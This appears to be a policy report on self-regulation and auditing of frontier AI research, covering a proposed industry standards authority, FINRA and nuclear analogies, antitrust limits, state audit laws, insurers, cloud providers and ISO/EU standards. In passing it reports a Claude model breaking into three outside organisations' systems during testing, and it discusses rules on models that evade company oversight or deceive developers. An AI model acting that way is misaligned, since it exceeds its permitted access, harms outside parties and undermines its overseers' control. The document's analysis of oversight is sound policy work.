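The second of Amodei's steps needs companies to act together. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already proposed a way to organise this. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July) calls for an American standards body, funded mostly by industry and supervised by the government. Its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community.

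The standards body would choose a set of benchmarks and count any model that scored high enough as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily share such models for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Models below the frontier, such as those from most universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

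Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported two days later that Amodei and Altman wanted something similar. The White House was soon reviewing such a proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, and officials drafted an executive order.

The order then stalled. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it publicly, and it failed to win enough support inside the administration. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved.

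Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing an AI safety standards body since before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively called the new body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

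The fullest account of the plan is in Chinese, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. SAFA would have four main functions:

- supporting outside tests of models before deployment
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already founded a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023 to work on safety research and good practice. The planners want SAFA to have more power to act than the Forum has, and some want it to test models itself. They haven't settled how it would divide this work with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which some of them think has too few resources. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation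 would help, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding one.

According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the companies have not said what the authority (SAFA) could do to a member that broke its rules. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The planners had discussed several well-known people as leaders, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet approached all of them. SAFA still appeared to be a plan in early December.

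### Whether SAFA would reach research

Most of SAFA's testing, like a release licence, would miss internal deployment. Under Hassabis's framework, the standards body uses benchmarks to determine whether a model counts as frontier, which it can only do once the model has been built.

The rules on incidents could reach further, since a reporting rule that covered internal tests would have applied to the Hugging Face break-in. SAFA's third function could also have a real effect on research. Companies describe their thresholds for automated research differently and attach different precautions to them. A common definition would let outsiders compare the companies and make it harder for a company to redefine a threshold just as its models reached it.

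Hassabis suggests that the standards body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier companies if the danger became serious enough. This is the only part of his proposal that would directly slow research. SAFA's reported functions don't include it, and a private body needs the government's help with this more than with any other function.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a different agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies accepted four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and board scrutiny. Amodei says the accord also recommends that the whole industry adopt something like his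 embedded evaluators.

Zuckerberg signed the accord for Meta despite opposing the standards body, which is some evidence that the accord is less demanding. Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules, though the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

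Audits and internal controls can cover research, so the accord might lead companies to manage experiments more carefully, but it doesn't appear to commit anyone to running fewer.

### Where FINRA's power comes from

Both Hassabis's framework and the plan for SAFA copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and punishes those that break the rules. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and also ordered it to repay customers about $12.6 million. It can also suspend people, bar them from the industry or expel a firm.

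Expulsion is a severe penalty because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA. Until 1983 a firm could choose direct supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) instead. Congress removed that option, so an expelled firm now has to stop dealing with the public.

The SEC in turn supervises FINRA. It approves FINRA's rules, can change them, and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. This supervision is a safeguard, and the Constitution may also require it. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling the broker Alpine Securities until the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the Constitution limits how much government power a private body can use on its own.

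SAFA as planned would resemble FINRA mainly in being private and funded by industry. It would have no federal supervisor, and membership would be voluntary, so a member that disliked a ruling could leave and keep selling its models.

Congress could change this. Bloomberg reported that the SEC would have supervised the body in the White House proposal. Under a 2005 law, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises a private body that writes and enforces reliability rules for the electricity grid, so Fortune's (2026) description of the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit power to delegate to self-regulatory organisations seems too narrow. The grid arrangement may be a closer model for AI than the SEC's, since a failure at one company can affect everyone connected to it.

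Even with FINRA's full powers, an AI regulator might have little control over research. FINRA can drive a brokerage out of business because it can't operate without customers. An AI company that lost the right to sell its newest model could still use it to design the next one for as long as its money lasted. A regulator can also miss a lot when its authority covers only part of a business. FINRA was responsible for the brokerage side of Bernard Madoff's firm, but he ran his multibillion-dollar fraud through the firm's advisory service, which was outside FINRA's jurisdiction.

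### How the nuclear industry polices itself

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They feared that another accident at any plant would turn the public against all of them. Every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO.

INPO's inspectors, who include staff from other companies' plants, visit each site about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. The grades are confidential, but the chief executives learn one another's results, which embarrasses those whose plants do badly. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance costs.

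INPO's influence depends partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. For years INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, and little improved. In 1987 the Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's board blaming senior management, and the company's leaders soon left. Without the shutdown, the letter might have had no more effect than the earlier complaints.

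INPO is probably a better model than FINRA for regulating AI research and internal deployment, because its inspectors look at daily work inside a plant and don't have to wait for a product to go on sale. AI companies also have a reason to cooperate similar to that of nuclear plant operators. Amodei thinks every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

The comparison with nuclear power is weaker on competition, because most nuclear companies in 1979 were regional monopolies with separate customers, so one could teach another to run its reactor safely without losing business. An AI company that let a rival's staff inspect its research might give away its most valuable methods. Independent evaluators would avoid this problem, but a chief executive might care less about their judgement than about the disapproval of other chief executives.

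### Antitrust law

Government supervision would also protect the companies from antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support.

A good motive is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The engineers' society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court struck the rule down because the law does not let an industry decide for itself that competition is too dangerous. In 1969 the Justice Department had accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled. AI companies would be delaying a risky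 technology rather than a safety technology, but they too would be competitors agreeing not to race each other in research.

Shared safety tests and accident reports carry much less legal risk than a joint limit on the speed of capabilities research, because they leave each company free to compete. A joint limit would be close to the conduct that antitrust law prohibits. Companies can avoid this problem by acting separately, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay, but then their competitors have no obligation to do the same.

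Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, describe the kind of agreement that would most need legal protection. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They all resume once they have studied the danger and put precautions in place. Alaga and Schuett consider versions that rely on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor, or a law. The contract would be the easiest for the companies to write but probably the hardest to defend in court. A shared auditor might not help much, because the companies would still have agreed to stop together.

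Stockbrokers have had more freedom to coordinate because the SEC supervises them. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court let the exchange fix its members' commissions, since Congress had given the SEC power over those rates. If SAFA's founders went ahead without federal oversight, they would therefore give up legal protection as well as the power to punish. They might still be able to write useful standards, but a binding slowdown would almost certainly need an antitrust exemption from Congress.

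### Conflicts of interest

Critics also doubt that AI companies should have such power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A limit that kept companies in roughly the same order could benefit the leader. Anthropic's own delay counts against the suspicion that it only wanted to protect its lead, since the delay slowed nobody else. But it doesn't show that Anthropic would support a rule that let its rivals catch up.

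Industry funding creates a similar conflict. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy list independence first among five questions about an AI standards body. They compare industry funding to the fees that credit rating agencies took from the banks whose investments they rated. The agencies lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber those from the industry, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that even this may not be enough, because public members can acquire conflicts too.

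One recommendation is that people paid entirely from non-industry money define what "safe" and "tested" mean, while the companies pay for shared testing equipment. This would protect the most important decisions, but somebody would have to provide the non-industry money. Hassabis wants industry to pay because testing large models takes expensive computers and scarce experts. A compulsory fee set by law might be a fair compromise, since a company couldn't cut its payment after a bad result.

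They next ask about national security, which doesn't arise in the same way for FINRA. A body with early access to every frontier model would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and some of its findings might need to stay secret. This is an argument for government involvement. But in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. The secret framework and the sudden withdrawal of Fable 5 give him a good case, although a private body could be just as secretive.

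Access and talent matter most for regulating research. Companies usually admit evaluators at their own discretion, under confidentiality agreements and for one release at a time. Evaluators who depend on a company's permission may hesitate to criticise it, and they won't see projects it withholds. Amodei's permanent evaluators would be a clear improvement, particularly if a law prevented Anthropic from removing them. The companies already employ most of the people able to do this work, so SAFA would have to pay very well or borrow its members' staff.

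Even an independent body would be limited by the difficulty of measurement, the last of the five questions. Models soon get nearly perfect scores on benchmarks, and a certificate can be out of date once a company changes its model. The danger of a research programme is even harder to measure, because there may be no model to test.

### Smaller developers and outsiders

A standards body run by the leading companies could also put their competitors at a disadvantage. SAFA would choose the benchmarks used to decide which models need assessment, and some people in the industry fear that open-source developers would have little say. SAFA's planners don't expect it to cover Meta or most open-source developers at first, but it could do so once their models became capable enough.

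The high threshold answers part of this objection, because a university or start-up far below the frontier would pay nothing and submit nothing. A developer just below the threshold would be worse off, because its larger rivals would write the tests it was about to face. The seats Hassabis proposes for independent experts and open-source representatives would help if they came with real voting power.

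If outsiders were exempt, SAFA could not punish a company that never joined. Insurers or large customers who insisted on certified models might give it some leverage, but this would affect products more than experiments. Hassabis would eventually apply his tests to every frontier model deployed in the United States, wherever it was made. This could keep a Chinese company from selling to American businesses through official channels, but it would not stop the company from doing research in China or publishing its models' weights for Americans to download.

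Foreign governments might help by adopting the same standards, but this depends on whether they see the body as legitimate. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American body funded by industry. They also think the public would distrust one that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. SAFA would probably have more influence abroad if it began with incident reports and shared tests, which other countries could use without accepting its authority over their companies.

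## Independent auditors, insurers and cloud providers

A company's promises about its research are easier to believe if an outsider has checked them. SAFA would certify auditors to do this, and some states are also making rules for auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026, citing concerns about "recent incidents".

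### How a private body gets California's approval

SB 813 creates an official status, the independent verification organisation (IVO). An IVO is a private auditor that the state has recognised as expert in assessing the risks of AI. The law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets out a process with five steps:

1. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency publishes the application requirements and the criteria for approval. Working groups advise it, and they must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.
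2. An applicant submits its qualifications, the tests and measures it proposes to use, and documents to back up what it says.
3. The agency considers whether the applicant can assess risks, has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses.
4. Once approved, the organisation can charge companies market rates for assessments, but the fee can't depend on the result.
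5. After at least 12 months, and every year from then on, the organisation reports to the agency and the legislature.

The agency also has to write procedures for suspending an IVO, for example over a conflict of interest, a misleading application or poor cybersecurity.

The first annual reports will probably not appear until 2029. They will cover the organisation's methods, funding and governance, but the law doesn't require them to include what the organisation found in any model.

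The companion law, AB 1405, requires the state to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

SB 813 states explicitly that companies don't have to hire an IVO, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the scheme as voluntary.

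The law also does little to open research to outside scrutiny. The criteria for approval concern models "in operation". This could include models used only by a company's own staff, but seems to exclude experiments and unfinished training runs. An IVO has no right of access, so it will see only what its client agrees to show it.

### How the bill lost its legal shield

SB 813 began as a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the whole text in March 2025. He also wrote the bill to pause self-improving AI.

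Under the new version, the attorney general would have chosen private bodies to certify AI products. To encourage companies to volunteer, it made certification a complete defence in court if a certified product injured someone or damaged property, except where the misconduct was intentional. The certifiers would have checked a developer's practices before and after deployment, so this version reached further into development than the law that passed.

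Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier. It told legislators that only a handful of bodies, including itself, had the necessary expertise, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Fathom (2026) says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate money. This makes it less likely that Fathom was working for the AI companies, but the law it promoted would still have created demand for its services.

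Consumer groups objected to the shield. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already take good safety standards into account, and that injured people shouldn't lose their claims because a private body had set bad ones. The committee's analysis gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't sue the company or the software's developer. The analysis also warned that certifiers might compete for clients by lowering their standards.

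Business groups opposed the bill too, even though it would have protected their members. The California Chamber of Commerce thought that terms such as "heightened care" were too vague and that the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to choose certifiers. TechNet, a technology trade group, preferred established standards organisations and thought the industry would have too little say.

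McNerney gave up the shield in two stages. In April 2025 he agreed to replace it with a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence. The January 2026 version dropped the presumption, as the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) summarises that version, which was built around a new state commission and IVOs.

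By the summer of 2026, the commission's job was to write two sets of standards, one for complying with the law and a more demanding one for safety. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The final law leaves out the commission too, along with both sets of standards. In a lawsuit, an audit is now relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

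Removing the shield was probably right, since a certificate from a private body is a poor reason to deny someone compensation. But it also removed companies' main reason to volunteer. The remaining incentives are the hope of a better reputation, some help in court, and perhaps pressure from customers. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, still opposed both laws because they might add to a patchwork of different rules, while OpenAI supported them.

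### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois requires outside audits of AI models under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls it the first state law to require them. A year earlier, a draft of California's SB 53 would have made large developers hire an auditor every year, but legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed.

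The Illinois law applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law's rules on safety plans, including the rule that it must follow its published plan.

These audits cover internal deployment. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company's plan to address the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using its own models in-house, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, without redactions.

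The audit mostly doesn't cover research on methods, because the safety plan applies to frontier models. Many of the experiments Barnett studied used at most about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power in the Illinois threshold. An auditor might come across such an experiment in a company's records but would have no duty to assess it.

A bigger weakness is that the auditor mainly checks whether the company did what it promised, so a company with a lax plan could pass easily. The state may not learn much from the audit either, because the company decides what to redact from the report before sending it to officials, and DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version.

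Yearly audits are also slow for this industry. Given how quickly Mythos 5 followed Mythos Preview, a company could develop, use and replace a model between two audits. Illinois partly makes up for this by requiring companies to send the state a summary of their internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months.

### Virginia and the federal proposals

Virginia's 2026 law, which Fathom welcomed as the first to advance the IVO framework through legislation, only orders a study. As introduced, the bill would have let organisations apply to a state agency for an IVO licence, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) instead requires a legislative commission to evaluate whether such a framework is feasible. The policy tracker PRIA gives the deadline as 1 November 2026, and the Virginia General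 Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) set aside $25,000 for the work. The study concerns standards for preventing injury and property damage, which suggests that any later scheme would deal with products more than research.

The Great American AI Act would give auditors more power than any of the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, and every large frontier developer would have to hire one twice a year. The auditors would see unredacted records and could talk to staff. They would judge whether a company's safety plan was adequate and whether the company had followed it. The center would receive the results and could refer cases to the attorney general for enforcement.

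The draft's three-year override of state laws might cover the Illinois audits. Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would leave stronger state laws in place. According to Transformer's December survey of AI bills, the revised version would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

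| Measure | Compulsory audits? | Access to internal deployment | Access to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | No | If the client allows it | If the client allows it |
| Illinois's act | Yearly from 2028 | Yes, through company records | Only where it bears on the safety plan |
| Virginia's act | No, only a study | None | None |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Twice a year | Yes, through records and staff | Probably only where it bears on the safety plan |
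| FRONTIER Act (proposal) | Sets up evaluations | Possible, if evaluators test models before release | Unlikely, since an evaluation needs a model to test |

### What auditors need to see

People have often audited algorithms without the owner's help. In 2020, for example, Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping tool favoured white faces over black ones, and the company's own tests later confirmed it. Outsiders can do this only with systems that the public can use, so an audit of a model used only inside a company depends entirely on auditors getting access.

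Anthropic proposed terms for this access in June 2026. An evaluator would get the unredacted version of the company's latest risk report, access to its most capable models, and reasonable answers to its questions. The evaluator would then publish a review stating any disagreement with the company's conclusions. Confidentiality rules would protect trade secrets but would not stop the evaluator from criticising the company.

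These terms are good for judging a model but less useful for judging a research programme, because the evaluator starts from a report the company wrote. If the company left out an experiment, the evaluator would probably miss it. Someone who worked in the laboratory every day, like the resident inspectors in the draft treaty, would be more likely to notice it.

### Who pays the auditor

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, are the standard cautionary example of private gatekeepers. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission began officially recognizing some of them, much as California will do with IVOs, and financial rules came to depend on their ratings.

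By the 2000s, the banks that assembled mortgage investments chose and paid the agencies that rated those investments. A strict agency risked losing the next contract to a more generous one. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's had given its highest rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. It later downgraded 83% of the securities that received that rating in 2006. Poor forecasts of house prices also contributed to the bad ratings, but the conflict of interest gave the agencies little reason to look for better forecasts.

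California and Illinois both ban fees that depend on an audit's result, and Illinois also forbids the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other. These rules address the most direct conflicts of interest, but they don't stop a company from hiring a more lenient auditor the following year. Because there are only a few frontier developers, an auditor could lose much of its income by upsetting one of them.

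The prospect of a job with a client creates a similar conflict. An early version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from working for a client within 12 months of an audit. The final law only stops them from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit. A longer ban would make auditors more independent, but might discourage people with the right skills from becoming auditors.

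A better solution is to take the choice of auditor away from the company. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to a randomly selected group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

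Measuring smoke is much easier than judging the risks of an AI model, so the effect might be smaller for AI. But the experiment is strong evidence that auditors behave differently when the client doesn't choose or pay them. California's AB 1 would have the state assign evaluators, and Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding. SB 813 includes neither idea.

### Competence and an agreed way to measure

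Even an honest auditor needs to know what to test. In a letter about AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent". These groups had an interest in delaying audits, but Fathom also estimates that only a handful of organisations could qualify.

A registration scheme could help the auditing profession grow, but it can't supply the methods auditors lack. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". An accountant can use such standards to check whether a company kept its records and followed its procedures, but the standards offer little help in deciding whether a model might deceive its developers.

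SB 813 lets each applicant propose its own tests and measures. This is sensible while nobody knows which tests work best, and the agency can reject poor proposals. But two approved organisations might reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a company could hire the one whose tests its model was likely to pass. The rating agencies at least had a fairly clear outcome to predict, whether a borrower would repay, but an auditor who calls a research programme safe may never find out whether that was correct.

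### Insurers

An insurer has a financial reason to be strict, since it pays when something goes wrong. It can charge a risky client more, insist on precautions or refuse cover. American insurers have inspected steam boilers since the 1860s for this reason.

Many insurers are cautious about AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to ordinary business liability policies. Some specialists do offer cover for AI. Armilla, for example, assesses a company's AI system and then arranges insurance, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, against losses if the system performs badly. This gives businesses a reason to test the AI products they use.

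Insurance gives a frontier laboratory much less reason to change its research. Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and there are hardly any for the disasters that most worry AI safety researchers. Suppose a policy would pay $1 billion after a catastrophe. The insurer would pay out an average of $1 million a year if the annual chance of a catastrophe is one in 1,000, and $10 million if it is one in 100. Nobody can say with much confidence which estimate is closer.

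The price also leaves out any harm above the policy's limit. If the catastrophe did $1 trillion of damage, a $1 billion policy would cover a thousandth of it, and the developer would go bankrupt long before paying the rest. Congress dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring plant operators to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. A rule like this for frontier developers would give each company a stake in its rivals' safety and give insurers a reason to ask about internal deployment.

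Insurers would still have no reason to look at small experiments. A test of a new training method on eight chips injures nobody, so it leads to no claim. If the method later helps another company build a dangerous model, any loss falls on that company's insurer, if it has one.

### Cloud providers

Many AI developers depend on computing power rented from cloud providers. The providers can see who is paying, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, so a large training run is hard to hide from them. They can also stop the run by cutting off the customer's access.

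Cloud providers must already refuse customers who are under American sanctions. In May 2025 the Commerce Department also warned that a provider may need a licence to let a Chinese customer use its chips if it knows the customer will train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The department had tried to go further in January 2024, when it proposed that providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large training runs. California's SB 1047 would have required companies that supply computing power for the most powerful models to adopt safeguards, but Governor Newsom vetoed it later that year.

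A cloud provider can know how much computing a customer uses without knowing what it is for. In 2025 Microsoft withdrew some cloud services from an Israeli military unit after newspapers reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft said it had checked its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data. Customers expect this privacy, and a provider that read their code to look for forbidden research would soon lose business.

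The largest providers also have conflicts of interest. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so refusing to host a training run for one of these companies could reduce both the provider's cloud revenue and the value of its investment. Google also trains its own frontier models in its own data centres, so no outside provider could refuse to host those training runs.

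A cloud provider would not notice a small experiment. The 10²¹ FLOP experiment described earlier would take eight H100s about 35 hours, or 280 chip-hours, which would cost $840 at $3 per chip-hour. The provider would see one customer renting an ordinary server for a day and a half. A laboratory that owned such a server wouldn't need a provider.

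## Standards organisations

Standards organisations exist to solve problems like the auditors' lack of agreed methods. A standard is a document in which experts agree on a way of doing something, such as building a shipping container or protecting a company's data. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

### Who writes standards

The two main standards bodies for AI, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are non-governmental. Their members are national standards institutions, whose contributions help pay for the work, according to K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025). In 2017, ISO and the IEC set up a joint committee on AI, SC 42, in which each country has one vote.

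The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose cryptography symposium prompted Meyer's warning letter in 1977, also writes standards, including the one for Wi-Fi. Individual engineers can join most of its AI projects without representing a country. In Europe the main bodies are CEN and CENELEC, which have 34 national members (Euronews, 2025).

ISO and IEC don't pay the experts who draft their standards, so the experts' employers usually cover their time and travel. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) reports that many standards bodies charge membership fees, rarely publish drafts, and sell finished standards for hundreds of pounds.

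### From proposal to publication

SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI, which came out in December 2023. An ISO/IEC standard normally goes through five steps:

1. Somebody proposes it, usually a national member. The committee votes on the proposal, and several countries have to offer experts.
2. A working group of those experts writes a draft.
3. The committee's members comment, and the group revises the draft until it has consensus, which doesn't have to mean unanimity.
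4. National members vote on the result over 12 weeks. It needs two-thirds of the votes from countries that participate in the committee, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it.
5. The group makes corrections, the members vote again if the changes are technical, and ISO and IEC publish the standard.

Abstentions aren't counted in votes on a draft ISO standard, nor are votes against it that give no technical reasons. The Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi report in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that 45 countries participate in SC 42. If those countries and no others voted, 12 objections could block a standard. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write or use AI standards, and report that ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop.

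### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks of a research team

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to have an AI management system, meaning a set of policies, responsibilities and procedures. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself, and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data, documentation and suppliers, and the organisation must justify leaving any out.

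The organisation also decides which of its activities the system covers. A company could get a certificate for its product division and leave out its research laboratory. If the company included the laboratory, a team like the one behind mHC would probably have to record who was responsible for the project, what data it used and what risks it had considered. The team could still run the experiment without anyone's permission, use as much computing as it liked and publish the method. The standard sets no level of risk at which work has to stop, because each organisation chooses its own criteria.

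Private certification bodies, rather than ISO itself, inspect organisations against ISO standards. The organisations they inspect pay them, which creates the same conflict of interest as with other auditors. If an organisation fails, they can only withhold the certificate. That matters to a supplier whose customers ask for one, but much less to a laboratory with nothing to sell yet.

Roberts and Ziosi name Anthropic among the standard's early users, so Anthropic had adopted it before the accident in which a Claude model got into three outside organisations' systems during testing. One accident is weak evidence against a management standard, but it shows that a company can have good procedures on paper and still have a serious containment failure.

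### How a voluntary standard gains force

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) describes several ways governments and markets can make a voluntary standard hard to ignore. Most depend on a purchase or sale.

| Source of force | How it works | Likely effect on AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | An agency writes the standard into its contracts | Limited to work the government buys |
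| Private contracts | A large customer requires its suppliers to comply | Small, since customers mostly care about the product |
| Liability and insurance | A court may treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, and an insurer may charge less | Small, unless the research itself injures somebody |
| Trade rules | Countries in the World Trade Organization should base their technical regulations on international standards | None on fundamental research, since the rules cover products and how companies make them |
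| Presumption of conformity | The law presumes that a company following the standard complies | Depends on whether the law covers research |

Purchasing can be quite an effective way to enforce standards. Managers at the US Department of Defense cite standards when they invite bids for software, put them in the contract, and later use them to judge the supplier's work. Trade rules on standards are weaker than they look, because they have exceptions for safety and national security and few disputes under them have ended successfully.

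Cihon's most encouraging example is ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management. By 2017 organisations in 171 countries held more than 360,000 certificates, although certification could cost over $100,000 per site. Companies paid partly to improve their reputation with regulators. The standard hasn't solved the world's environmental problems, as Cihon concedes, but it got ordinary companies to spend money on something that mostly benefited other people.

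Frontier AI companies face less pressure from customers to adopt standards. A supermarket chain can impose a standard on a small supplier that depends on its orders, but developers of general-purpose models have customers across many industries. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that few customers have enough power over AI developers to insist on certification. They found that companies rarely adopt international AI standards, though ISO/IEC 42001 is something of an exception.

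### The late European standards

The AI Act, which mostly covers products, gives standards more force than any other AI law does. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard, one that the European Commission has approved and listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the part of the Act that the standard covers. Without such a standard, the company has to work out for itself what a phrase such as "appropriate level of accuracy" means.

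In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. They missed the April 2025 deadline. The Commission extended it to August 2025, and they missed that too, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, gives several reasons for the delay in the AI standards requested by the European Commission. The committee was unusually large and diverse, which made consensus slow. The Commission had also asked for standards in areas where nobody had an established method. Similar delays occur in other fields, and the revision of a European cement standard has taken more than a decade.

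In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures to speed up their standards work. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts who would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The aim was to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first harmonised standard for the EU AI Act. Prickett reported in *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime* that national members received the draft for comment around the end of October 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission then checked it against the Act. It took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. That was 41 months after the Commission's request, slightly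 longer than the EU took to turn its first proposal for the AI Act into published law. A week later, it was still the only harmonised standard for the Act.

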